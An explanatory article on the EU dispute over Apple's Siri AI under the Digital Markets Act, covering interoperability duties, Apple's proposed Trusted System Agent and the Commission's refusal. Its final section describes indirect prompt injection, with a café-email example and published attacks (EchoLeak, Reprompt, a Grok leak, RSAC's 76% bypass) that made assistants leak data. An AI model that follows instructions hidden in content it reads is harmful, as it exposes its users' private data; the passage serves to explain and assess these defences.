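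The wording elsewhere in the law supports the Commission. Article 6(4), on app stores, allows measures to protect integrity and, separately, settings that help users protect their security. Article 7, on messaging services, mentions integrity, security and privacy, whereas Article 6(7) mentions only integrity.

Apple can still argue that some security risks are also risks to integrity, because the DMA doesn't define the term and an assistant that someone has tricked into changing settings or deleting files damages the system as well as the user's privacy. Article 8 also requires gatekeepers to comply with data protection and cyber security law when they open their systems. Apple can therefore build in protections, but on the Commission's reading it can't use security or privacy as a separate reason to refuse access.

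### What could a rival to Siri AI ask for?

Suppose Apple launched Siri AI on iPhones in Ireland, but Anna preferred another company's assistant and asked it when her mother's flight lands. Siri AI could search her messages for the flight number and then text her mother that Anna is on her way. Under Article 6(7), the other assistant's developer could ask Apple for access that lets its assistant do both about as well. Anna would have to agree, because the European Commission describes Apple's duty for Siri AI as subject to user consent.

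The closest guide to what Apple would face is the European Commission's detailed decision of 16 July 2026 on assistants for Android, Google's phone system. The Commission hasn't issued one for the iPhone. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* (Alphabet is Google's parent company) explains that Google must open 11 features that its own assistant, Gemini, can use. In one example, which is very close to Anna's, an assistant shows a user the flight number stored in their email app when their partner asks about it in a message.

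For some of these features, Google may first require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards and obtain a certificate.

| What the assistant does | Android feature | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Starts when the user says a wake word | Always-on hotword detection | No |
| Finds a flight number in data that apps keep on the phone | Centralised access to apps' data | Yes |
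| Makes suggestions based on what is on the screen | Context-aware intelligence | Yes |
| Sends a message or schedules a meeting in another app | Structured on-device integration | Yes |
| Orders groceries by operating an app in the background | Screen automation | Yes |
| Turns off Bluetooth or dims the screen | System integration | Yes |
| Uses AI models already installed on the phone | System-level on-device models | No |

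Finding the flight number and texting Anna's mother both use features that Google is allowed to restrict to certified assistants. For both, an assistant can reach only what the user and the app make available. The apps Google must open include Gmail, Calendar and Messages, so the Commission will probably ask Apple to open its Mail, Calendar and Messages too.

Apple said in its June notice that EU regulators would make it give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device", without the user's continuing control. But Article 6(7) ties other systems' access to Siri AI's own, so theirs would be that broad only if Siri AI's were.

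Apple had better grounds for the word "any". The Commission wrote in its 2025 decision that Apple may not choose which third parties benefit from interoperability. Its April 2026 draft measures for Android contained no certification scheme either. It added one in July, five weeks after Apple's announcement. Wolters Kluwer calls the scheme a blatant contradiction of the Apple decision and thinks the more likely explanation is that the Commission sees assistants that act for users as riskier than watches and headphones. That seems plausible, and it gives Apple a good argument for a similar scheme. But the Android decision binds only Google, and it is still unclear what the Commission would accept on the iPhone.

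### When would Apple have to provide it?

Apple and the Commission seem to largely agree on when rivals must get access. Apple wrote in June that it would have to give rivals access as soon as it offered Siri AI in the EU. Article 6(7) gives no extra time for new features, and the six months that Apple had after designation ran out in 2024. Similarly, under the Android decision, if Google adds a new function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it when Google's own services do.

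Google got more time to open the features Gemini already had to other assistants. It has until 1 August 2027 for most of them, and another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. Gemini remains on European phones in the meantime.

Apple could reasonably see this as unequal treatment, because it had asked for 18 months to open the iPhone gradually while offering Siri AI. Google has no formal exemption, and the Commission's decision sets out how Google must comply in future without taking a position on whether it complied before. In practice, though, a company that has already launched its assistant gets a timetable for providing access, while one that hasn't is expected to provide it from launch.

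The DMA allows few exceptions. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can suspend a duty that would threaten the economic viability of a gatekeeper's EU business. Apple would find this hard to show because it sells iPhones in the EU without Siri AI. The Commission can also grant exemptions on grounds of public health or public security. A gatekeeper can ask the Commission to examine whether its planned measures would meet the DMA's requirements, but the Commission may decline.

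### The 2025 decisions on the iPhone

The European Commission used Article 6(7) to give Apple detailed instructions before Siri AI existed. Its *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) announced two "specification decisions" on 19 March 2025. A specification decision sets out binding measures for complying with a duty, but it doesn't find that the company has broken the law or impose a fine.

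According to the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*, one of the two decisions covers nine iOS connectivity features for devices such as watches, headphones and televisions. Apple must, for example, let owners of other companies' smartwatches receive notifications with pictures and reply to them. It must also allow alternatives to AirDrop, its file-sharing system, and to AirPlay.

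The other decision covers the process developers use to ask Apple for access. The Commission told Apple to provide better technical documentation, a predictable timetable and a way to settle disputes.

Neither decision deals specifically with AI assistants. But a developer that wanted Siri AI's functions would presumably have to use the request process, and its record so far isn't encouraging. The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that campaigns for software anyone may use, study and change, criticised the measures from the start for their weak documentation duties and long deadlines (FSFE, 2025). The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) reports the charity's later count that none of 56 formal requests had led Apple to develop a new solution. Of 16 closed requests with public outcomes, Apple had refused ten on technical grounds.

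The charity is hardly a neutral source, since it has supported the Commission against Apple in court, and the totals don't show how many of the requests were reasonable. Even so, a rival assistant's developer could easily wait a long time if Apple launched Siri AI first and dealt with requests afterwards.

### Apple's court challenges

Apple argues that Article 6(7) itself is unlawful because it is disproportionate and infringes the company's right to property. Apple told the General Court at a hearing in October 2025 that the DMA places "hugely onerous and intrusive burdens" on gatekeepers (MacRumors, *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court*, 2025).

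Apple lost that case on 8 July 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) explains that the judges refused to consider Apple's challenge to the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) because that duty wasn't the legal basis for the designation Apple was contesting. The FSFE welcomes the result in *Legal Corner* (2026) but acknowledges that the court didn't rule on the substance of Article 6(7).

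Apple has also challenged the specification decisions, and this challenge concerns Article 6(7) much more directly. *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (MLex, 2025) reports Apple's argument that the Commission exceeded its powers and made errors over Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing. In July 2026, FSFE was still preparing to take part in the case. A victory for Apple could also weaken the Commission's position on assistants, depending on the grounds. For now, Apple has to treat the duty as valid.

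### What would Apple risk by launching anyway?

If Apple launched Siri AI on EU iPhones and kept its functions from rivals, the Commission could open a non-compliance case, which it would aim to decide within 12 months. It can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for the previous financial year and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make the company obey a decision.

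Apple had sales of about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the maximum fine of 10% would exceed $40 billion. The Commission has stayed far below that limit. In April 2025 it fined Apple 500 million euros under the DMA, a little over 0.1% of a year's sales. The limit rises to 20% if a company repeats the same or a similar breach for the same service within eight years. The 2025 fine concerned Apple's App Store rules for developers, so it wouldn't double the limit for a first interoperability breach on iOS.

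Apple could also launch a more limited Siri AI on the iPhone that uses only functions other companies' apps already have. Apple would then have little left to open up under Article 6(7). But such an assistant probably couldn't search Anna's messages, and without that ability HomeView would lose much of what Apple advertises.

### Why do Macs have Siri AI?

The Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad, but not those of Apple's other devices. Siri AI's availability in the EU follows the same division, with one exception.

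| Device | Has the Commission designated its operating system? | Does Apple offer Siri AI on it in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Yes, in September 2023 | No |
| iPad | Yes, in April 2024 | No |
| Mac | No | Yes |
| Vision Pro | No | Yes |
| Apple Watch | No | No, because it needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI |

*Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) gives the same explanation for the Mac and the Vision Pro. The Next Web listed the watch among the devices that would get Siri AI, but Apple's notice rules this out. The DMA doesn't impose the duty on the watch's software, but Apple made the watch depend on the phone, much as it later did with HomeView.

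The DMA's app store rules apply to the Mac's app store. The General Court confirmed in July that Apple's app stores for its different devices form a single designated service. But Article 6(7) applies to designated operating systems and virtual assistants, and the Commission has designated neither on the Mac.

The iPad's designation matters for HomeView because the display can use an iPad instead of an iPhone to confirm a person's identity. If Apple could offer Siri AI on iPads in the EU, some households there could meet HomeView's conditions without a new iPhone. HomeView doesn't accept a Mac for confirming identity.

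### Does the law ban HomeView?

The DMA does not ban HomeView. The Commission hasn't designated the display's operating system, and a product that went on sale in November can't have had 45 million monthly EU users for three years. The Commission could try to designate it without those numbers, but it would have to show that the display was, or soon would be, an important and entrenched gateway to customers. That would be difficult to show for a device that Apple doesn't sell in the EU.

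A shop in Munich that imported HomeViews from London wouldn't breach the DMA by selling them, because its duties apply to gatekeepers. Apple could also sell the display there itself, but it would face legal risk from how the iPhone treated competing products.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also made this point about Siri AI, telling reporters in June that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products in the EU", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. He is right about the law, but that doesn't show who is to blame. A condition that a company can't safely meet would keep a product off the market just as a ban would. Whether Apple could safely meet the DMA's condition is a technical question that can't be settled from the law's wording.

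In February 2024, Apple announced that it would remove web apps from the iPhone's home screen in the EU, saying that complying with the DMA would create security problems. It reversed the decision on 1 March after talks with the Commission, which maintains that the law never required the removal. The reversal shows that Apple sometimes revises its position on what it can offer under the DMA, but it doesn't show that Apple is wrong about Siri AI, because web apps can do far less than an assistant that reads messages.

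Article 6(7) could also affect HomeView as Apple hardware, because it covers features available to the gatekeeper's hardware as well as to its services. HomeView relies on the iPhone for its identity check. If Apple sold the display in the EU with that check working, a company making a rival display could ask for the same information from iOS. The same would apply to a reduced HomeView without Siri AI, as long as it still used the iPhone to recognise people. Such a request would have a reasonable chance of succeeding, because the Commission has already required Apple to open iOS functions to other companies' watches and headphones.

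## What did Apple propose, and why did the Commission refuse?

Apple proposed to put a layer of its own software, called the Trusted System Agent, between rival assistants and the data on an iPhone. Apple hadn't built the agent yet, so it asked to launch Siri AI in the EU first and phase the agent in over 18 months. The Commission refused because rivals would have had to wait for access that it says the DMA gives them as soon as Siri AI launches.

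The two sides don't dispute that outline, but they disagree about how hard Apple tried to find a solution and whether the Commission properly considered the one Apple offered.

### Apple's account

Talks began long before the public argument. Gruber (2026) quotes a Financial Times report that Apple first proposed the technical fix in November 2025 and named it later. Gruber adds that Apple sent a team that included engineers to Brussels that winter to present it.

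In its notice of 8 June, Apple wrote that it had "designed" the agent and shared its plan for a gradual rollout. It then wrote, "The European Commission said no," and added that the Commission had not agreed to any of its proposals. The notice describes only the agent and the gradual rollout, so it is unclear whether Apple made any other proposals.

Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, blamed the regulators' "refusal to engage constructively". Joswiak, the marketing chief, was harsher. He told the French technology site Numerama that the Commission had completely ignored Apple's concerns, according to *Le coup de gueule d'Apple contre l'Europe* (Lellouche, 2026). *Joswiak carga contra Bruselas sobre Siri AI en Europa* (Aznar, 2026) reports that he said at a session in Cupertino that the Commission was asking for something that would endanger users' privacy.

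Joswiak also told reporters that the Commission wanted Apple to run "a very risky experiment" on tens of millions of people. In *No Siri AI in EU*, a collection of reactions with commentary, Tsai (2026) finds this hard to reconcile with the Commission's having told Apple not to launch without access for rivals. Joswiak's phrase would make sense only if Apple had been required to launch Siri AI before the agent was ready, which it was not.

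### How would the agent work?

Little about the design is public. In its notice, Apple calls the agent an intermediary that would let virtual assistants "safely access the same features and capabilities as Siri AI" on devices in the EU. The Financial Times described a layer between a device's data and another company's AI model, which would let the model use personal information without having full access to it. Bloomberg reported that Apple's solution would have limited the data assistants could access.

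With such an agent, Anna could ask a rival assistant when her mother's flight lands. The assistant couldn't open her messages, so it might ask the agent for the flight number. The agent would find the number in the messages and pass it on without sharing the rest of what her mother wrote, and the assistant would then look up the arrival time.

Siri AI searches more directly, using a semantic index it builds from the user's messages and other data. The index is organised by meaning, so Siri AI can find a message that uses different words from the question. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, quotes this explanation from Numerama, along with Joswiak's warning that a third party with open access could read every message, delete photos and act inside apps without the user knowing. Apple intended the agent to prevent this.

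Kyle Howells, one of the people Tsai quotes, thinks the idea defeats its own purpose. Howells gives the example of a user asking for directions to the place where a friend suggested swimming. A rival assistant would have to rely on Apple's layer to find the place, so Apple's model would do the part that requires intelligence.

This is a serious objection. Suppose Anna's mother wrote only "same flight as at Easter". Some software has to work out that the flight number is in a message from the spring. If the agent does this, the rival is only as good as Apple's search, and Anna gains less by choosing it. If the agent instead gives the rival enough messages to work it out, it protects less of her privacy. Apple promised equal capabilities and limited data, but it hasn't explained publicly how the agent would provide both.

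Tsai also worries that the agent would lock in the limits of Apple's technology and Apple's position as gatekeeper. Tsai cites BrowserEngineKit, Apple's toolkit for companies that want to use their own browser engines on iPhones, as a precedent for a layer that Apple doesn't rely on itself. Apple has less reason to keep a layer fast and complete when its own product doesn't use it.

Even Gruber, who mostly takes Apple's side, doubts that the agent would have gone as far as the Commission wants. Gruber would be "rather flabbergasted" if it allowed what the Commission requires on Android, such as letting assistants run in the background without restriction. If that is right, Apple could have finished the agent and still not met the Commission's demands. On the iPhone, though, the agent would be compared with what Siri AI can do.

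### The Commission's account

Regnier replied for the Commission on 9 June at a regular briefing in Brussels. He said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). In Heer's longer extract, Regnier acknowledged "a few contacts" with Apple. He said Apple was unable to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards, and instead asked to be exempt from its interoperability obligations for at least 18 months.

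Regnier objected that, while the exemption lasted, other assistants would not have had the same chance as Siri AI of being chosen by iPhone users. He called EU law "non-negotiable" and said a police officer wouldn't exempt a driver from the speed limit either.

That comparison isn't quite fair to Apple, because a driver can read the speed limit on a sign, while Article 6(7) requires "effective" interoperability without specifying what software would provide it. Apple wanted to know whether its design would qualify.

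MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* made Regnier's reply sound harsher by leaving the 18 months out of the quotation and describing the request as a "blanket exemption". In the fuller extract, Regnier describes an exemption of at least 18 months rather than a permanent one.

The Commission's statements also varied a little. *« Ce n'est pas à eux de décider »* (Imperatrice, 2026) summarises its reply to Numerama as blaming Apple's refusal to give competitors the same access as its own assistant. Regnier had instead called Apple unable to find a solution. *Apple wants Europe to blink* (Hart, 2026) reports that another spokesperson, Ricardo Cardoso, described "regular contact" with Apple, whereas Regnier had mentioned only a few contacts. Cardoso's main point was that Apple "did not develop proposals for DMA compliant interoperability solutions", words the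 Commission also used in its statement to Neowin (*EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU*, 2026).

The European Commission also answers the question "Has the DMA stopped Apple from releasing Siri AI in the EU?" on its public page about the DMA, where it calls Apple's explanation incorrect. The page has no date, but Lefebvre was comparing it with Apple's account by 18 August.

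According to that page, Apple is free to launch Siri AI in the EU or keep it out. If it launches, it must give other companies equivalent access, with the user's consent, though it can protect the integrity of iOS. It must not use its control of iOS to favour its own assistant, or decide which AI tools people in the EU can use. It also cannot have an exemption of "18+ months", which the Commission says would be against the law.

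The Commission adds that an exemption might have entrenched Apple in the new market for AI assistants. It doesn't estimate the size of this effect. But the DMA is meant to prevent such harm in advance, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for proof that rivals have lost customers.

### A phased rollout or an exemption?

Apple called its request a "phased rollout", emphasising what rivals would eventually get, while the Commission called the same request an "exemption", emphasising what rivals would lack in the meantime.

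"Exemption" describes the legal effect more accurately. Rivals' right to equal access begins when Siri AI launches, and Apple still hadn't built the agent in July. A September launch would therefore have given Siri AI functions that other assistants couldn't match, at least at first. Apple might have opened some of them within weeks and others much later, but it hasn't published a schedule.

The Commission's account is also incomplete. Regnier said Apple had asked for an exemption "instead of trying to find" a compliant solution, but a Commission official later told the Financial Times that Apple had presented the general concept of an agent. The official said the concept lacked concrete details and that Apple had "focused on obtaining a green light to delay the compliance". Apple's proposal may well have been too vague to accept, but it was still an attempt at a solution.

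The length of the wait is also uncertain. Apple wrote of 18 months, while the Commission said "at least" 18. If Apple's 18 months began with Siri AI's release on 14 September 2026, they would have ended in March 2028, about seven months after Google's main deadline for opening Android to other assistants. Heer seems to count from June, which gives late 2027.

| Point | Apple's account | The Commission's account | What the public record supports |
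|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The DMA prevents a launch on iPhones and iPads | Apple alone decided | The DMA contains no ban, but it sets a condition that Apple says it can't safely meet |
| Did they talk before June? | Yes, and Apple presented a technical proposal | Yes, in "a few contacts" or "regular contact" | Both confirm contact; the minutes aren't public |
| How developed was the agent? | Apple had designed it and explained it in detail | It was a general concept without concrete details | Apple hadn't built it by July; the design isn't public |
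| What were the 18 months for? | A gradual rollout of the agent, with Siri AI already available | An exemption of at least 18 months | Both confirm that Apple wanted to launch before rivals had full access |
| What did the Commission reject? | It agreed to none of Apple's proposals | An exemption, which the law doesn't allow | The Commission refused the delay; whether it ruled on the agent itself is unclear |
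| What must rivals get? | "Nearly unlimited access" to a device | Access equivalent to Siri AI's, with the user's consent | Article 6(7) ties rivals' access to what Apple's own services have |

The table doesn't show whether the Commission ever rejected the agent itself. Tsai notices that Apple doesn't quite claim it did. In the notice, "said no" comes directly after the plan to launch first and open up later. Apple then adds that the Commission "did not agree" to any of its proposals, which could mean that the Commission never decided on the agent itself. In that case, the Commission might still accept the agent if Apple finished it before launching Siri AI.

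At least some of the documents that could settle this exist, but the public can't read them. On 9 June someone asked the Commission for its correspondence with Apple about Siri AI, the minutes of their meetings and any assessment of the agent. Officials first extended the deadline because several departments held relevant documents, then refused the request. The exchange appears in *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI" and the "Trusted System Agent"* (Biehler, 2026). The existence of these documents doesn't show that Apple's proposal was detailed.

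Apple could publish the proposal itself. Michael Veale, who teaches technology law at University College London, and Jan Penfrat of the campaign network European Digital Rights told Hart they couldn't properly assess it because Apple hadn't made it public.

### Should Apple have built the agent first?

Gruber's defence of Apple is mainly about the order of events. As he tells it, Apple asked whether the proposed agent would comply. The Commission replied, in effect, that Apple should build it first and would get an answer after competitors had given their views. Apple didn't want to spend up to two years on a complex system for the EU alone and then learn that it had wasted the effort.

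Several critics responded by pointing to how Apple runs its own App Store. Wojtek Pietrusiewicz, whom Tsai quotes, points out that when developers ask Apple whether it would approve an app idea, Apple tells them to build the app and submit it. Tsai adds that Apple doesn't approve apps that break its rules just because the developer promises to comply later.

The analogy is good, and awkward for Apple. Tsai still has some sympathy with the company, because building something the regulator might reject is risky. But Apple has far more money than an app developer and can keep selling iPhones in the EU with the feature switched off. A small developer whose only app fails Apple's review may have nothing to sell.

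The Commission could also have given Apple a clearer answer. In January 2026 it opened the specification proceedings that led to July's decision on Android. If it had opened proceedings for Apple at the same time, Apple would have known the requirements two months before it released Siri AI. Apple would still have had to build the system, and the Commission might have specified something quite different from Apple's agent. Apple's notice doesn't mention asking for such proceedings.

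Friso Bostoen, a professor of competition law at Tilburg University, asks why Apple needed 18 months at all. He told Hart that the requirement was predictable and that Apple should have worked on it alongside Siri AI. The dates support this, since Apple was already developing a more personal Siri when it postponed that version in March 2025, 18 months before it released Siri AI in September 2026. Apple later rebuilt the assistant, so some early work on access for rivals might have been wasted, but it had time to do more than prepare a proposal.

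Apple's position after the refusal is harder to defend. In its notice, it promised to "continue working" on bringing Siri AI to the EU, but Numerama reported from its interview with Joswiak that none of Apple's engineers were working on ways to open Siri AI to competitors. Apple might have meant talks with regulators, or, as Tsai suspects, it was counting on a legal or political solution. William Gallagher, whom Tsai also quotes, gives the more generous explanation that Apple had spent hundreds of thousands of engineering hours on EU compliance and no longer knew what to work on.

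Gruber believes Apple's claim that the proposal was detailed, because Apple made it on the record while the Financial Times's official was anonymous. That argument is weaker now that the Commission says on its website that Apple developed no "concrete proposal" that would comply, and Cardoso has made much the same point on the record. Neither Apple nor the Commission has released the proposal.

Nick Heer, in a later comment that Tsai includes, argues that with the DMA nearly four years old, either the Commission is misdescribing Apple's efforts or Apple came badly prepared. The truth could also lie between the two, if Apple's engineers explained the agent's purpose and structure at length but left out what a regulator needs most, such as which data rivals would get and when.

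### Does Apple gain by keeping rivals out?

Battelle (2026), in *Who Should Govern Us, Apple or…The Government?*, focuses on Apple's business interests rather than the negotiation. The DMA would let independent developers reach iPhone users who give permission, and Apple would prefer to avoid that competition. Battelle sees a larger question behind this, which is whether a company or an elected government should decide how AI systems may use people's data.

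Apple has a commercial incentive to refuse access. An assistant that can read messages and operate apps may become the main way people use their phones, and Apple would rather that assistant were Siri. But Apple could also have a sincere security reason to refuse. Keeping Siri AI out of the EU also hurts Apple, which gives up HomeView sales there and leaves its European customers with a weaker iPhone.

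Gruber argues, against the Commission, that Apple loses little by keeping HomeView out of the EU. He says Apple has little reason to build a special version because iPhone owners there are unlikely to switch to Android, whose assistant the Commission had also found non-compliant. His claim about Android's assistant is wrong, because the Commission had only sent Google draft measures, which are not a finding of non-compliance. The rest of his argument also helps Apple's critics, because if customers have no better alternative, Apple can withhold a feature without losing many of them, and the DMA is supposed to address that lack of competition. Tsai calls the result a market failure or a legislative failure, depending on how one looks at it.

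Holwerda goes further than Battelle and accuses Apple of lying. He says Apple wanted the 18 months to give Siri AI a "massive head-start" and establish it before anyone could compete. The Commission also worries about a head start, but Holwerda overstates Apple's request. He writes that Apple also wanted to escape the EU's privacy and consumer protection laws, whereas Regnier spoke only of interoperability obligations under the DMA. Apple would still have had to obey EU data protection law.

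The Commission says Apple is free to withhold Siri AI, but objects to Apple blaming the law for it. Unlike the Commission, some of Apple's critics argue that the company is anticompetitive whether or not it launches a feature in the EU, a position one of Holwerda's readers joked about.

Steve Troughton-Smith, also in Tsai's collection, argues that the demand comes from the law, not the Commission. The law does require equal access in general, but it doesn't specify whether an intermediary would be good enough. The Commission therefore has to interpret it, and Apple can reasonably complain if it won't do so in time. Jack Wellborn blames both sides, calling Apple greedy and spiteful and the enforcement of the DMA "difficult and capricious".

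Penfrat calls Apple's public campaign "very much a lobbying tactic". Apple gave part of its June keynote to the EU dispute, published a separate notice and held press briefings about it. In China, where regulation also kept Siri AI from launching, Apple told customers in a one-sentence footnote. By July, European officials were reporting that they had received hundreds of emails from people who accused Brussels of depriving them of new technology. In October, *Sans Siri AI en Europe* (Lellouche, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Apple was using the missing assistant to pressure the Commission.

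Apple was probably trying to turn public opinion against the Commission, even though its Irish product page for the speaker doesn't mention the dispute. This doesn't show that Apple invented its reasons, because a company that sincerely thought a law was dangerous would also campaign against it. The agent's design would be better evidence of Apple's motives. If the agent gave rivals nearly everything Siri AI has, it would be much harder to accuse Apple of only wanting to keep them out.

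## How strong is Apple's security argument?

Apple says rival assistants need an intermediary because attackers can hijack AI systems. In its June notice, Apple wrote that security researchers had already shown such systems stealing passwords and photos and permanently altering files, but it named no research. It had given references a month earlier in its response to the Commission's draft measures for Android (Apple, 2026). In that response, Apple acknowledged that the measures don't bind it but argued that the same rules would dismantle the iPhone's security model.

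The danger is real, but Siri AI faces it too. Whether a rival would handle it worse probably depends on the rival, and there seem to be no published figures comparing rivals with Siri AI.

### How can an email hijack an assistant?

Suppose a café emails Anna a newsletter. The café has added a line in tiny print at the bottom, asking any AI that reads the email to end its answer by praising the carrot cake. When Anna asks her assistant for a summary, it gives her the café's new opening hours and then praises the cake.

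This is a harmless case of prompt injection. A language model, the kind of AI behind these assistants, receives Anna's request and the newsletter together as text. It cannot reliably distinguish Anna's instructions from the rest of the text, so it may also follow the café's. Researchers call the attack "indirect" when the instructions arrive in material that the assistant reads for its user.

An assistant that only writes summaries can't do much damage if someone hides a malicious instruction in the text it reads. It becomes dangerous when it reads such text and can also access private data and send information out, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In *Secure your app*, a June 2026 talk for developers, two Apple engineers use Willison's phrase but replace "sending information out" with the broader category of any action with side effects. In one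 of their examples, a user wants to message their mother, but an injected instruction makes the assistant message the attacker instead.

The engineers also mention attackers who want to steal money, delete data or control physical devices. The last threat matters for HomeView, which operates locks and heating.

### What have researchers shown?

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and documents. They planted instructions in a single email. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something unrelated, it followed the instructions and leaked data, even though the recipient hadn't clicked on anything. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, from June 2026, reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it.

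Apple's main example is a later attack on Copilot called Reprompt, which the security company Varonis disclosed in January 2026. According to Apple, a malicious email took over the assistant after one click and made it leak the user's personal data. Apple's other example is less relevant because it concerns Vertex AI, a Google platform for building AI systems, rather than a phone assistant. Both examples were weaknesses that security researchers disclosed. Apple calls them "real-world incidents" but doesn't mention any victims.

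Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes two more demonstrations from one week in August. One made Copilot reveal a password from the user's inbox. The other made Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, reveal users' chats and other personal information. The researchers had told xAI about the problem in June, but the attack still worked when the article appeared on 20 August.

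Google's assistants have had similar problems. Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, recommends a study of attacks on Gemini-powered assistants, including the Gemini mobile app. The study's title describes such attacks as practical and dangerous.

Apple is right that researchers have hijacked assistants and used them to steal data. These demonstrations are weaker evidence for its claim that the risks are "quickly increasing in frequency and scope", because they show that an attack can work, but not how often criminals try one or how many people they harm.

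### Does Siri AI have the same weakness?

Siri AI also reads private data, takes in text from strangers and acts in apps. In March 2025, when Apple postponed the more personal Siri, Willison's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* called this the worst possible combination for prompt injection. Willison had a hunch that security was behind the delay, though Apple hadn't given that reason.

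Apple acknowledges the weakness. Its technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) lists susceptibility to prompt injection among the risks inherent in such models. In the June talk, Apple's engineers warned developers that an attacker could misuse their apps through Siri, and called solving indirect prompt injection "an active research area". Apple gave this talk at the conference where it presented Siri AI and complained about the DMA.

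The closest thing to an outside test is an attack on Apple's on-device model from before Siri AI. In *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, researchers from RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, tried to make the model give a response of their choosing. They assembled 100 prompts at random, using material that, according to 9to5Mac, included Wikipedia paragraphs as the harmless text. The attack got past Apple's protections 76% of the time. With only 100 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

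In the example RSAC shows, the model merely insults the user, so that figure doesn't mean that three out of four attacks would have stolen someone's data. The researchers argue that an attacker could have used the same control to get any data an affected app could reach, such as health records or family videos. They estimated that between 100,000 and a million people used such apps. RSAC told Apple about the attack in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4. RSAC saw no sign that criminals had used the attack.

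Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of Siri AI, even since its release in September. Scientific American noted in June, before Apple released it, that no independent researchers had tested it. RSAC's 76% may not hold for Siri AI, which uses newer models and has additional safeguards. Apple's privacy promises don't establish how secure Siri AI is either. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading Anna's messages on their way to a server, but an assistant could still misuse messages it is allowed to read.

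Apple has described some of those safeguards. When Siri's model chooses an action in an app, the system assesses the action's risk before the app carries it out, and Siri asks the user to confirm if the risk is high. Some actions also require the user to unlock the device. Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, a reply to a developer's question, explains that developers can add such checks themselves.

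Even setting a timer can be risky, because an attacker's text could end up in the timer's label, and the assistant would read it when the user later asked for a list of timers. The system therefore accounts for the situation as well as the type of action. This is careful engineering, but Apple gives no figures in the talk on how often the system stops an attack.

### Are rival assistants more dangerous?

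Apple responds to the charge that Siri AI has the same problem by arguing that a platform owner can deal with it better. It says the maker of an operating system has an incentive to protect users, while an app developer may not. It also says only the operating system can enforce limits across the whole device, for instance by keeping sensitive screens out of an assistant's view.

The argument about incentives combines two risks. The first is that a dishonest developer uses an assistant to spy on people. This concern has some basis, and Apple cites a 2016 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission warned Android developers about code that listened for inaudible signals in television advertisements. The second, which Apple emphasised in June, is that a stranger hijacks an honest developer's assistant. The developer's good intentions do little to prevent this. Microsoft has a strong incentive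 to protect the companies that pay for Copilot, but researchers still got data out of it.

The argument about the operating system is stronger. An assistant with direct access to Anna's messages could send them anywhere before the iPhone could stop it. Siri AI's larger models run on Private Cloud Compute, while a rival would probably use its own servers. Apple objected that the Android draft explicitly let apps send user data to the cloud, which would make theft hard to distinguish from normal use. But outsiders can't fully check Apple's own cloud. Scientific American pointed out in June that people largely had to take Apple's word for the security of the arrangement for Siri AI's largest model, which Apple reportedly derived from Gemini.

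Each additional assistant with full access also gives attackers another possible route into the phone. If Siri AI and a rival each had a 1% chance of letting an attacker in during a year (an invented figure), a phone that gave both full access would have a risk of nearly 2%, assuming the chances were independent. But if Anna switched Siri AI off and used the rival instead, no more assistants could read her messages than before. Her risk could rise or fall, depending on which assistant was safer.

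Apple's security argument is hard to reconcile with its policy on the Mac. Mac users can already give other companies' apps access to their files and let those apps control other apps, yet Apple still offers Siri AI on Macs in the EU. Apple could answer that it designed the iPhone to keep apps more strictly separated, and that people carry their phones everywhere and store more personal information on them. Those are fair reasons for more caution on the phone, but they don't show that the danger is unmanageable.

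Apple's May response also weakens its June warning of nearly unlimited access. Apple argues in the response that a gatekeeper doesn't have to support uses that it doesn't pursue with its own services, so rivals could do no more than Siri AI can.

Chawake (2026), in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast*, writes that chief executive John Ternus is pressing engineers for a Siri that acts more independently, which Apple could deliver as early as 2027. Greater independence would increase the harm a hijacked assistant could do, whether it was Siri AI or a rival with the same access.

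### Is the user's permission enough?

The Commission's first safeguard is user choice. Under its Android decision, people decide which assistants to install and can explicitly consent to what each may access. Apple replies that people can't meaningfully understand permissions that last, affect the whole phone and interact with one another. It adds that EU data protection law offers several legal grounds for using personal data because consent isn't always informed.

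Apple's security argument is largely right, at least for prompt injection. A user who lets an assistant read her email agrees to let its developer handle her messages, but not to let a stranger control the assistant by putting instructions in an email. She can't tell from a permission screen which future emails will contain such instructions.

Asking the user to confirm an action just before it happens works better. If the assistant is about to text Anna's flight details to a number she doesn't know, she can stop it. Apple already relies on this check for Siri AI. Because the check comes after the model has chosen an action, the iPhone could probably run it for another company's model too. But people tire of confirming things, and the check can't protect data that has already left the phone.

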